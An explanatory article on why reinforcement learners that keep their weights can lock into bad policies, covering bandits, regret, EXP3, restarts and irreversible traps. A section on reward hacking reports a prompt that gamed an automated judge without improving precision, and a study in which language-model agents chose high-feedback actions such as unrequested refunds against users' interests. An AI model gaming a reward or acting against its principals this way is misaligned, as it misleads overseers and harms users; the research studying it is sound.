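# Whether AI learners that keep their weights across episodes can get stuck in bad policies

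## What it means for a learner to be stuck

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the learner, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board games, control robots, and match taxi passengers with drivers, and to refine language models.

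A learner's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In most modern systems, the policy is stored in the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a game of chess or a taxi ride. After an episode, the world may go back to a starting state, but the weights usually do not. A learner with persistent weights therefore starts each episode with everything that earlier episodes left in them, including mistakes.

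Whether enough further learning will correct a bad policy depends largely on where the learner's data come from. The learner would recover if the bad policy earned little reward and that low reward pushed the weights away from it, towards a better policy.

### The learning loop

A reinforcement learner's policy picks its actions, which determine the situations it encounters and the rewards it observes. It typically observes nothing about the actions it did not take. The learner uses its observations to update its weights, which changes the policy and therefore its next actions. A program that learns to label photographs sees the same photographs whatever it guesses, but a reinforcement learner's data depend on its policy, so it may never see the evidence that a bad policy is bad.

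Most deployed systems avoid the loop because their developers train them and then freeze them, as Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) point out in *Position*. Their exceptions include Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day, and the ride-hailing company Lyft's matching system. Cursor Tab learns from users' reactions to its suggestions, and deploying a model and collecting the data for the next one takes an hour and a half to two hours. Lyft's system learns from completed matches, and each assignment also moves a driver, which changes the matches available afterwards.

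### Two options and one unlucky start

The loop can trap even a learner with only two options and no neural network. Option A succeeds with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.5, but the learner doesn't know this at first. It tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher average so far. The two running averages act as the weights, since they carry over from round to round and determine the next choice.

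Suppose that A fails on its first trial and B succeeds, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A's average is now 0 and B's is 1. B's average will fall towards 0.5 as failures come in, but it can never reach 0, because the first success stays in the record. So the learner picks B in every later round, and A's average stays at 0. On average, the learner gets 0.2 fewer successes per round than it would by picking A, or about 200 fewer over a thousand rounds. It keeps learning, but this only makes its estimate of B more accurate, and the error is in its estimate of A.

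Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, cite this kind of bad start as the classic failure of a greedy learner, one that always takes the option that currently looks best. The figure of 0.15 understates the risk, because if both first trials fail, the averages tie at 0 and the learner then stays for good with whichever option succeeds first. When a coin flip breaks the ties, that option is B in 5 out of 12 such cases, which adds about 6 percentage points to the risk. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, analyse the same set-up with any number of options and prove that the greedy learner almost surely ends up on a single option for ever. It settles on the option whose running average has the highest low point, so one early losing streak can determine the outcome even after a good first trial.

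The standard measure of such losses is regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned over a whole run minus the reward the learner earned.

The obvious remedy is exploration, which means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) introduce the simplest version as a remedy for the greedy failure. The learner picks an option at random in a fixed share of rounds. If that share is 10 per cent, the learner stuck on B tries A in about one round out of twenty. A's average climbs from 0 towards 0.7, and the learner switches once it passes B's. If B's average is 0.5, the switch takes between 50 and 100 rounds on average.

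The exploration that freed the learner also keeps reducing its reward. After the switch, the learner still picks B in one round in twenty and loses 0.2 each time, an average loss of 0.01 per round for as long as it runs. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) points out that a constant exploration rate keeps a learner acting at random long after it has strong evidence. A rate that shrinks over time avoids this. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a schedule in which the rate falls roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of rounds, and the average loss per round goes to zero.

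In practice, exploration burdens the present user for the benefit of later ones, and a platform cannot force its customers to try unfamiliar products, as Slivkins and his co-authors note. Zhou and colleagues study a compromise in which the learner stays greedy but adds some imaginary successes and trials to each option's record. With one imaginary success in one imaginary trial, A's score after its first failure is 1/2 instead of 0. B's score will eventually dip that far, so the learner will try A again, though A may fail again and never be retried. As the imaginary record grows, the probability of settling on the wrong option falls exponentially, but the learner spends longer on options it will eventually drop. For a short enough run, they calculate that it is best to add no imaginary record and accept the risk of lock-in.

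### Four kinds of lock-in

Lock-in means a learner keeps a bad policy forever, or for longer than any period that matters in practice. The term covers four situations that need different remedies.

The greedy learner above has a positive probability of permanent lock-in. Some runs go well, but others never recover, however long they continue. Slivkins and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of problems, though the probability may be very small.

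A learner can also be certain to escape a bad policy eventually but take too long to do it. A common learning rule, the policy gradient, raises the probability of actions that earned more reward and lowers the others. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in the simplest setting, with a fixed set of options and no changing situations, this rule reaches the best option with probability 1 at any constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Its simulations used four options, with ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. At learning rates of 1 and 10, every run reached the best option. At 100, one run in ten was still far from it at the end, and at 1,000, three in ten were. Escape can be this slow because once one option has nearly all the probability, the learner hardly ever samples the others, and its updates shrink almost to nothing.

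Learning can also be slow for reasons other than large steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs an environment with at most three actions per state in which the number of updates needed to converge grows doubly exponentially with how far ahead rewards matter. This happens even when all actions are equally likely at the start, episodes begin evenly across all states, and the learner uses exact gradients with no sampling noise. The environment was designed as a worst case, and ordinary tasks may be far easier. Still, a proof of eventual convergence alone gives no reason to expect a learner to escape a bad policy within any useful time.

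A third difficulty arises when a change in the task turns a good policy into a bad one. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, use "belief inertia" for the lingering influence of old observations on new choices. In one of their examples, one option always pays 1/2, while another pays 0 for the first half of the run and 1 for the second. A learner that explores at a fixed rate records zeros from the second option before the change, and afterwards needs at least as many ones to bring its average up to 1/2. Since it tries the option at the same rate before and after, there is at least an even chance that catching up takes as long as the whole period before the change. Exploring more does not help, because it also adds more zeros. Whatever the rate, the worst-case regret is at least one eighth of the number of rounds. A learner can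 discard old observations instead, but Mendelson and Tadmor show for one standard method of this kind that the learner must then keep re-testing inferior options whose records it has discarded.

The last situation is damage to the world. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell in advance which is which. A learner that picks the wrong action may learn that it was wrong, but it cannot go back. States like Hell, from which the learner cannot reach better states, are traps. Exploration, which solved the two-option problem, can cause the loss here.

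### Restarts and the places where mistakes persist

People often suggest restarting a stuck learner, which can mean at least three things. An environment reset returns the world to a starting state while the learner keeps its weights. A weight reset replaces some or all of the weights with new random values. A new run of the algorithm erases everything the learner has accumulated and begins again with new random draws.

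Environment resets are so common in research that they are easy to overlook. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps. It reports that standard methods struggle when resets become rare and often get stuck in some part of the state space. For example, a robot arm can push an object beyond its own reach, and then only an outside intervention brings the object back. Resets undo this kind of damage, at least in a simulator or a laboratory, but Behdin and colleagues observe that they are seldom available in deployment. Resets also don't correct the learner's own errors. Every round of the two-option problem already begins from the same state, and the greedy learner still stays on B.

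A new run does help in that problem, because it samples the first trials again. The chance that three independent runs all begin with a failure of A and a success of B is 0.15 cubed, or about 0.3 per cent. Someone then has to compare the runs and keep the best one, which amounts to exploration from outside the learner.

The clearest early experiments on resetting a learner's weights are in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022). In the first, a learner training a simulated four-legged robot to run collected only 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million more steps of experience. The second experiment used a learner that performed badly because it had updated too often on its early data. The researchers gave its replay buffer, the store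 of past experience it trained on, to a copy with fresh random weights. The copy learned quickly, which showed that the stuck learner had collected adequate data but its weights could no longer make use of them.

Wiping the weights removes whatever is wrong in them, whether a distorted estimate, an action probability close to zero, or a loss of plasticity (the network's ability to change its outputs in response to new data). It also removes every skill the weights held. Nikishin and colleagues saw performance drop after each reset and recover, often within a few thousand steps, because they kept the replay buffer and trained the new weights on it. When they emptied the buffer as well, results became much worse. For a large language model, a full wipe would also discard the original training on text, so developers would more plausibly return to an earlier saved version.

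Resetting the weights also doesn't fix mistakes stored outside them. The buffer may be one-sided, as the record of option A is. Many systems built on language models keep their weights fixed and learn by writing notes to themselves. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a faulty rule in such a text memory can return after it is deleted. The rule shapes the system's actions, the records of those actions go into memory, and the system later derives the same rule from the records. The paper reports associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but don't prove it. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) reports experiments in which an error faded when the system kept merging old conversations into one updated summary, but persisted when it stored each conversation as a separate entry. Mistakes can also have effects outside the system that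 a reset doesn't undo, such as a broken machine or users whose tastes a recommender system has already changed.

### Policies that earn too little and policies that do harm

The policies discussed so far are bad by the learner's own reward. Option B earns less than option A, and a learner that found this out would switch. A policy can also earn a high reward but be bad for the people it affects. This is usually called reward hacking, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as doing well on the proxy reward the learner receives but poorly on the true reward.

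A reward can differ from what people want because it condenses many things they care about into one number. For example, a flawed grader may give a sound proof and a fabricated one the same score, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

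The remedies above don't work against a policy of this kind, and some make it more likely. Exploration helps a learner find whatever earns more reward. If a harmful policy earns the most, a learner that explores well will find it more reliably than one that explores badly, and may well find it again after a weight reset. A learner following that policy has no regret to reduce, because no other policy earns more reward.

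Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give the example of a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback, and which starts to offer refunds that nobody requested. They tested seven leading language models on 40 hand-written cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a memory of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best feedback record against the interests of the user or the business. The models' weights stayed fixed and the researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the test measures how readily a model follows a misleading record, not how often one would form in ordinary use. In the refund case, more feedback of the same sort would only strengthen the link, so someone would have to change the reward or check the results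 against something else to break it.

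## What no-regret theorems promise and what they leave out

The greedy learner that settles on option B loses 0.2 successes per round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Mathematicians have designed learners that provably avoid this, even when the rewards follow no fixed probabilities. Their theorems are the strongest general argument that a learner with persistent weights will leave a bad policy. But most of them measure regret only in the situations the learner itself brought about, so a learner that has ruined its own situation can have no regret by that measure.

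### External regret

The theorems cover a run of T rounds, in each of which the learner picks one of K actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1, without seeing the rewards the other actions would have given. The literature calls whatever sets the rewards the adversary, though it can be something with no hostile intent, such as a market or a population of users. An oblivious adversary sets rewards that depend only on the round and the current action, while an adaptive adversary's rewards can also depend on the learner's earlier actions.

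Write xₜ for the learner's action in round t and uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for its reward. External regret compares the learner's total with that of the best fixed action y:

External regret = max over y of E[ Σ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) ] − E[ Σ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) ]

Both sums run over all T rounds, and E is the average over the learner's random choices. The first sum replaces the current action with y but keeps the learner's earlier actions. Researchers call a learner "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

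### How EXP3 gets away from a bad action

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, write out a standard no-regret algorithm called EXP3. It keeps one weight per action, all equal to 1 at the start, and a number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much it explores. Each round has four steps:

1. Give each action a probability equal to (1 − γ) times its share of the total weight, plus γ/K.
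2. Draw an action with these probabilities and collect its reward.
3. Divide the reward by the probability of the action drawn. The result is that action's estimated reward, and every other action gets an estimate of 0.
4. Multiply each action's weight by exp(γ × estimated reward / K).

The division in step 3 compensates for how rarely the learner tries some actions. In the two-option problem, where A succeeds with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.5, suppose γ is 0.1 and bad luck has pushed the probability of choosing A down to about 0.05, the lowest it can go. A success of B now multiplies B's weight by only 1.05, while a success of A counts twentyfold and multiplies A's weight by 2.7. Successes of A are rare, but the logarithm of A's weight still grows by an average of 0.035 per round, against 0.025 for B. These averages don't depend on the current probabilities of choosing A and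 B, so A eventually overtakes B however far it has fallen behind.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) bounds EXP3's external regret over T rounds with K actions by √(7TK ln K), even against adaptive adversaries. With two actions, the bound is about 312 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.03 per round, and it falls to 0.003 per round over a million rounds. Since each round on B adds 0.2 to the regret, the learner plays B in at most about 1,560 of the 10,000 rounds, on average over many runs. The guarantee also rules out permanent lock-in in this problem, because if a learner had even a small chance of staying on B forever, its average regret would settle at a positive number instead of going to zero.

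The bound limits total regret over the run, not the regret of the final policy. A learner could spend its last 1,500 rounds on B and still satisfy the bound. A developer who stops training and keeps the final policy therefore has no guarantee of how good it is. Picking the policy from a randomly chosen round is safer in theory, because its expected shortfall against the best fixed policy equals the average regret.

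### A first action that decides everything

In the two-option problem, earlier actions don't affect later rewards. In a variant where they do, the first round gives no reward. Every action after that gives a reward of 1 if the learner chose A in the first round, or 0 if it chose B.

A learner that opens with B earns nothing. Its external regret is also zero, because in the rounds that actually arose, A would have paid nothing either. To capture the loss, Arora, Dekel and Tewari define policy regret, which puts the fixed action into the whole history:

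Policy regret = max over y of Σ uₜ(y, y, …, y) − E[ Σ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) ]

Against an oblivious adversary the two definitions agree. In this example, over 1,000 rounds, they come apart completely:

| First action | Reward earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 999 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 999 |

EXP3 chooses B first with probability 1/2. If it does, every later reward is 0, so every estimate is 0 and the weights never change. The learner keeps trying both actions equally often forever but learns nothing useful from this exploration, even though the theorem about its external regret still holds.

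Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that a learner could reduce its external regret by making the alternatives worse. If taking some action always lowers the reward of every action to the minum in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating it has almost no external regret, because after the first time, no other action would have given a higher reward.

They also prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary. With K actions, any learner must have some action that it plays first with probability p of at least 1/K. The adversary gives no reward in any round if the learner opens with that action, and the maximum reward in every round if it opens with any other. The learner then loses about pT on average, while always playing a different action would have lost nothing.

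The proof fixes the learner first and then builds a world to defeat it. The theorem therefore implies that no learner is safe in every reactive world, but some learners can still succeed in particular ones. For instance, a learner that happens to open with A does perfectly in the example above. The proof also relies on a world that never recovers from one action, which is the simplest kind of trap.

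A less drastic adversary can defeat EXP3 in particular. It copies the algorithm's calculations and gives each action a loss equal to its current probability, so likelier actions get higher losses. EXP3's probabilities drift towards equality, and with two actions it keeps losing about 1/2 per round. If the learner had stuck to either action, its average loss would have gone to zero.

### Worlds that forget

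The negative result depends on an adversary whose rewards always depend on the learner's first action. If rewards depend only on the current action and the m before it, Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to convert an ordinary no-regret learner into one with low policy regret. The converted learner repeats each action for a batch of more than m rounds, then gives the original algorithm the batch's average reward as if it came from a single round. Earlier choices affect only the first m rounds of each batch. In the remaining rounds, the learner gets the reward it would have received had it always played that action, which is the reward used to calculate policy regret.

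For EXP3, this gives policy regret of at most about (m + 1)(7K ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The average per round still goes to zero, but more slowly than for external regret. With two actions and a million rounds, the recommended batch is about 47 rounds, and the bound is about 0.04 per round for a memory of one round and 0.23 for a memory of ten. At a memory of 46 rounds, the bound exceeds the total reward available, so it guarantees nothing. A learner that knows m can reduce the bound's dependence on m by choosing its batches better, but it can't improve the exponent in general. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) credits Dekel and colleagues with a 2014 proof that 2/3 is the best possible exponent for bandit learners.

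Assuming bounded memory therefore means assuming that the world recovers from mistakes. Arora, Dekel and Tewari compare this assumption to a condition used by Ryabko and Hutter (2008), who proved that a learner can eventually do well in environments that allow rapid recovery.

Whether a no-regret guarantee is possible also depends on the benchmark. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) considers a learner that must compete with the best possible sequence of actions, not just the best fixed action. This is impossible even against an oblivious adversary, because rewards can depend on a new unpredictable bit each round, and the best sequence in hindsight matches every bit.

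### When low regret of one kind means high regret of the other

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that low policy regret can conflict with low external regret, even though policy regret looks like a stricter version of external regret. In their construction, repeating the same action for a third time or more gives a reward of 1/2. Switching after playing the same action twice gives 1, but the round after a switch gives 0 whatever the learner does. Over T rounds, a learner that always plays A earns T/2, as much as any fixed action can, so it has no policy regret. But given the history of As, playing B would have earned 1 in each round, so the learner's external regret is also about T/2.

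If the reward for switching is exactly 1, a learner can keep both policy regret and external regret low by cycling through A, A, B, B, which also averages 1/2 and has no external regret. If the reward is 0.9 instead, the cycle averages only 0.45, because every switch loses more reward than it gains. Any learner with low policy regret must then mostly repeat the same action, which gives it high external regret.

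The same conflict appears in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which two learners that minimise external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two players of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, earn 0.6 each. Yet tit-for-tat does worse on external regret, which grows in proportion to T because defecting would have paid more in every round if the partner had still cooperated.

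Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that such conflicts need not arise between self-interested players. They prove that if both players use no-regret algorithms that react only slightly to the other's most recent moves, as EXP3 does, both also have low policy regret. This is only partly reassuring, because players can have low policy regret even when both keep defecting. Policy regret compares the learner only with fixed actions, and an opponent of this kind would keep defecting against a learner that always cooperated.

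Liu and colleagues therefore propose a measure that compares the learner with strategies that respond to the history of play. On this measure, a pair of tit-for-tat players has low regret. Learners can keep this regret low only if the comparison strategy doesn't change too fast and neither it nor the opponents respond in completely different ways to every different history. The algorithms they analyse again assume that the influence of old moves fades, here exponentially.

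### Opponents that respond to whole policies

Most reinforcement learners face more than a single repeated choice. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies a learner with A actions and an opponent who interact over episodes of H steps in an environment with S states. The opponent chooses its policy in response to the learner's policies, including the current one.

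An opponent with unlimited memory can again force policy regret that grows in proportion to T. But limiting the opponent's memory is no longer enough to make efficient learning possible. An opponent that ignores the learner but changes its policy arbitrarily between episodes can make the number of episodes needed for learning grow exponentially with H. Even an opponent with a fixed response rule and a memory of one episode can prevent efficient learning, because its responses to two almost identical policies may be unrelated. The learner then has to try the policies one by one. With 2 actions, 10 states and 5 steps, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about a thousand trillion.

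Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid this problem by assuming what they call a consistent adversary. If two of the learner's policies agree in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there, whatever the policies do elsewhere. In the example, the learner then has only 5 × 10 × 2 = 100 responses to estimate instead of 2⁵⁰. Against such opponents, their algorithms have policy regret that grows in proportion to √T. When the opponent's memory is longer than one episode, the learner plays each exploratory policy for m − 1 episodes before collecting data, so that the opponent is no longer reacting to earlier policies. The bound for this case also gets worse when some situations are very rare, and they could not establish whether that is unavoidable.

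They defend consistency as natural for an opponent that pursues its own interests, but it is still a strong condition. It rules out, for example, a taxi driver who leaves a platform after bad matches in one district, because leaving also changes what happens in all the others. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) replaces consistency with a smoothness condition, under which small changes in policy produce only small changes in response. It proves the same √T rate when the players see only part of the state, and extends the result to unbounded memories that fade geometrically.

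### Restarts for a changing world

A learner can also have no external regret and still miss out on reward when the world changes by itself. Suppose again that a steady option always gives a reward of 1/2, while a second option gives 0 until the halfway point and 1 afterwards. Sticking with either option throughout earns T/2, so a learner that always chooses the steady option has no external regret, even though switching to the second option halfway through would have earned it 3T/4.

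Besbes and colleagues measure regret against the best action in each round instead. Low regret by this measure is impossible if rewards can change without limit, so they cap the total change with a variation budget V. They measure this change by adding up, over the run, the largest change in any action's expected reward from each round to the next. For these two options the total is 1, from the single jump halfway through the run.

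Rexp3 runs EXP3 in batches and resets the weights to 1 at the start of each batch. For K options, T rounds and a budget of V, the recommended batch length is (K ln K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3) rounds. With two options, a million rounds and a budget of 1, that is about 11,150 rounds. When the second option improves halfway through, the old weights can hold the learner back only until the current batch ends. A learner that keeps plain averages and explores at a fixed rate may need the remaining half a million rounds to catch up.

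Because Rexp3 discards what it has learned after each batch, it has to find the better option from scratch about 90 times in this run. Shorter batches give it fewer observations and so noisier estimates, while longer batches mean that more of its observations are out of date. At the best batch length, regret grows roughly as (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of actions. Their proof uses an environment where the best action changes without warning at regular intervals, and its advantage is too small to detect before the next change.

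The guarantee holds only if the budget V grows more slowly than T. If the rewards keep changing at a steady rate, regret grows in proportion to T under any schedule. In simulations with 20,000 repetitions per setting, regret grew roughly as T^0.70 when the budget was fixed, close to the predicted exponent of 0.67. When the budget grew as T^0.9, regret grew in proportion to T. The designer also has to know or guess T and V in advance to set the batch length.

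None of this helps when the learner's own actions have changed the environment. The budget limits changes that would have happened whatever the learner did, and a restart removes old information about them. In the first-action problem, a learner that opened with B has no misleading information to forget, because every action gives a reward of 0 from then on. A restarted EXP3 would still earn 0, as would a neural network with freshly reset weights, but resetting the environment would help. Even by the stricter measure of Besbes and colleagues, the learner's regret in those rounds is zero.

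### Learners that cannot store what they need

EXP3 stores one number per action, so treating each of 2⁵⁰ policies as an action would take an impractical amount of memory. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund et al., 2023) argues that a learner with too little capacity keeps incurring regret even if its environment never changes.

Their example is a stream of bits in which each bit differs from the last with a fixed but unknown probability. The learner earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With enough memory, it can estimate the probability of a flip, and its average regret goes to zero. A learner that can store only one bit does best to store the latest one, because it needs that bit to predict the next. It then has no room for an estimate and must rely on its designer's initial guess about how often bits flip. Suppose the guess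 is 0.6 and the truth is 0.2. The learner predicts a flip every time and is right in 20 per cent of rounds, whereas always predicting no flip would be right in 80 per cent. It never improves, although most rounds provide evidence against its policy.

Whether this counts as a bad policy depends on what it is compared with. No other one-bit learner does better on average across the cases its designer thought possible. But a bad policy can evidently persist even when the learner explores enough and the world doesn't respond to its actions. Kumar and colleagues add that in a complex world, a small learner may do better to keep only what it will need soon, and to keep forgetting and relearning for as long as it runs.

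### A predictor that prevents exploration

A learner can't benefit from exploration if it never reaches the state where it plans to explore. *stuck exploration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how this can happen with a repeated version of Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment from decision theory. A driver finds a hitchhiker in the desert and offers a lift to town only if he predicts that the hitchhiker will pay on arrival. In the repeated version, being left behind is very bad for the hitchhiker but not fatal.

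Suppose a learner in the hitchhiker's place decides to explore by not paying the next time it is in town. A driver who predicts perfectly foresees this and leaves it in the desert. The learner never gets to town to try not paying, so its plan carries over to the next round, and the same thing happens every round.

The post's remedy is to tie exploration to the round number. If a pseudo-random rule picks round 50 for the experiment, the learner spends round 50 in the desert and can pay again in round 51. It still never finds out what happens when it refuses to pay in town, and sees only that it always pays there. According to the post, an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about the world could infer from this that someone is predicting it. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent that is separate from its environment, could not make this inference directly.

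A commenter on the post suggests that the learner should choose at random between paying and refusing before each round, commit to the choice, and adjust the odds afterwards while keeping both probabilities above zero. The learner is then comparing whole policies, and it soon finds that rounds go better when it has committed to paying. This works for two policies but, as the commenter concedes, not for a very large number. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's result for consistent adversaries does not apply either, because the driver's decision in the desert depends on what the learner would do in town.

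*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* considers a driver who predicts perfectly except in one randomly chosen round out of 10,000, when the driver picks up everyone. The stuck learner would wait 10,000 rounds on average before it could carry out its experiment. The result might not help it, since a passenger who is already in town always saves money by refusing to pay. A learner that judged refusal by that saving alone would make refusing its policy, and the driver would leave it in the desert again.

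## Environments in which a mistake cannot be undone

Exploration and further learning help only if a learner that discovers a mistake can still act on what it has learned, and some environments don't allow that. For example, a surgical robot that has cut an artery may not get another chance, unlike the hitchhiker in the desert, who gets one in the next round.

Researchers usually describe environments with lasting consequences as Markov decision processes. Such a process has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for each possible next state. That probability depends only on the current state and action. For a taxi-matching system, the state might be the positions of all the cars and waiting passengers, and an action might assign a car to a passenger.

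### Heaven or Hell

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem described earlier, suppose that Heaven gives a reward of 1 in every round after the first and Hell gives 0. In one version of the problem, action 1 leads to Heaven, and in a second version, action 2 does. The learner has seen nothing when it chooses, so it picks action 1 with the same probability p in both versions. Over T rounds, its average loss is (1 − p)(T − 1) in the first version and p(T − 1) in the second. The two losses add up to T − 1, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more. Over 1,000 rounds, any learner therefore loses about 500 or more on average in at least one of the two versions.

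As with the general limit on policy regret, a larger network or a better learning rule wouldn't help, because the learner lacks information.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an environment with two actions. One keeps the learner where it is, with a reward of 1 each round, and the other moves it permanently to a state where the reward is 0. Exploration can therefore ruin a learner that has been doing well. If a learner that otherwise takes the safe action picks at random in 10 per cent of rounds, it has a 5 per cent chance of taking the harmful action in each round and about a 0.6 per cent chance of avoiding it for 100 rounds. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low-regret guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

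### Assumptions that remove the problem

Most guarantees for Markov decision processes exclude Heaven or Hell by assumption. They often assume that the environment is communicating, meaning the learner can eventually get from any state to any other. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives the lowest regret that a consistently good learner can have in such environments. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an algorithm that achieves it in the long run. Its regret grows as K × log T, where T is the number of rounds and K depends on the environment. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles this term. A learner that stops exploring too soon can still stay with a bad policy in a communicating environment, but no mistake puts any state permanently out of reach.

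In a multichain environment, the learner cannot reach some groups of states from others. This isn't always a problem. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which nobody can undo but many people want. It uses "irrecoverable" only for environments whose separate parts offer different long-run average rewards under the best policy. In the Heaven and Hell example, those averages are 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, the largest difference the reward scale allows.

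Resetting the environment between episodes also removes the problem. A learner that lands in Hell in its first episode can take the other action in the second, so with episodes of 100 rounds it loses 99 rounds to the mistake. It still has to visit Hell to learn each such lesson. Kosoy argues that learning this way is unacceptable with an expensive spacecraft or in surgery, if no simulator is realistic enough to train in.

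A third approach keeps the trap but changes how success is measured. As with external regret, the learner is evaluated only in the states it reached. Plaut and colleagues observe that a learner in Hell then counts as successful, because every action there gives a reward of 0. Their own measure, like policy regret, compares the learner with a reference policy run separately from the same starting state. If that policy goes to Heaven and the learner goes to Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1.

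### Agents that must try everything

Judging a learner from its current state is a weaker standard than requiring low regret. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that trying to meet even this standard can destroy an agent.

They consider every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those in which the whole history matters. The value of a policy is the reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write V*(h) for the best value available after a history h, and V(h) for the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

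V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1 as the history grows.

A weaker version requires only that the average of this difference over time goes to zero.

The theorem also depends on the No Heaven Assumption, which is that the agent's value in the real environment does not approach 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward repeatedly, but not almost all the time for as far ahead as it plans. Without this assumption, an agent whose value was already close to 1 could safely stop exploring.

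Suppose an agent often stands on a certain roof, has jumped off it nine times, and never jumps again. Some computable environment behaves like the real one until the tenth jump and then gives the maximum reward forever. Because the agent never makes that jump, everything it sees fits both environments equally well. In the second environment, jumping would have a value of 1, but the agent's own value stays below 1 by at least a fixed margin each time it stands on the roof, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore jump a tenth time and, by the same argument, an eleventh.

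In general, such an agent must try every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose that in one of these situations, some course of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried. After 500 attempts, the agent's chance of having survived is below 1 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero.

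The theorem covers any event, not just destruction. With probability 1, each event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. For agents that meet only the weaker version of the definition, the theorem covers events that remain accessible in a positive share of rounds. Cohen and his co-authors call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They concede that the word would be odd for a program that only plays chess. But a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great deal of ordinary ability to become incapable of self-destruction.

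The argument assumes that the agent must succeed in every computable environment, however absurd. The conclusion would not apply if a designer could safely exclude the world where the tenth jump leads to Heaven, but the designer would need to know in advance which possibilities to exclude. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never settle the question. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the destruction comes.

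### When fear of a penalty prevents exploration

An agent can avoid this outcome by exploring only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring. AIXI, the idealised agent mentioned earlier, does this. It starts with a prior probability for every computable environment, updates these probabilities as it observes the world, and takes the action with the highest expected value.

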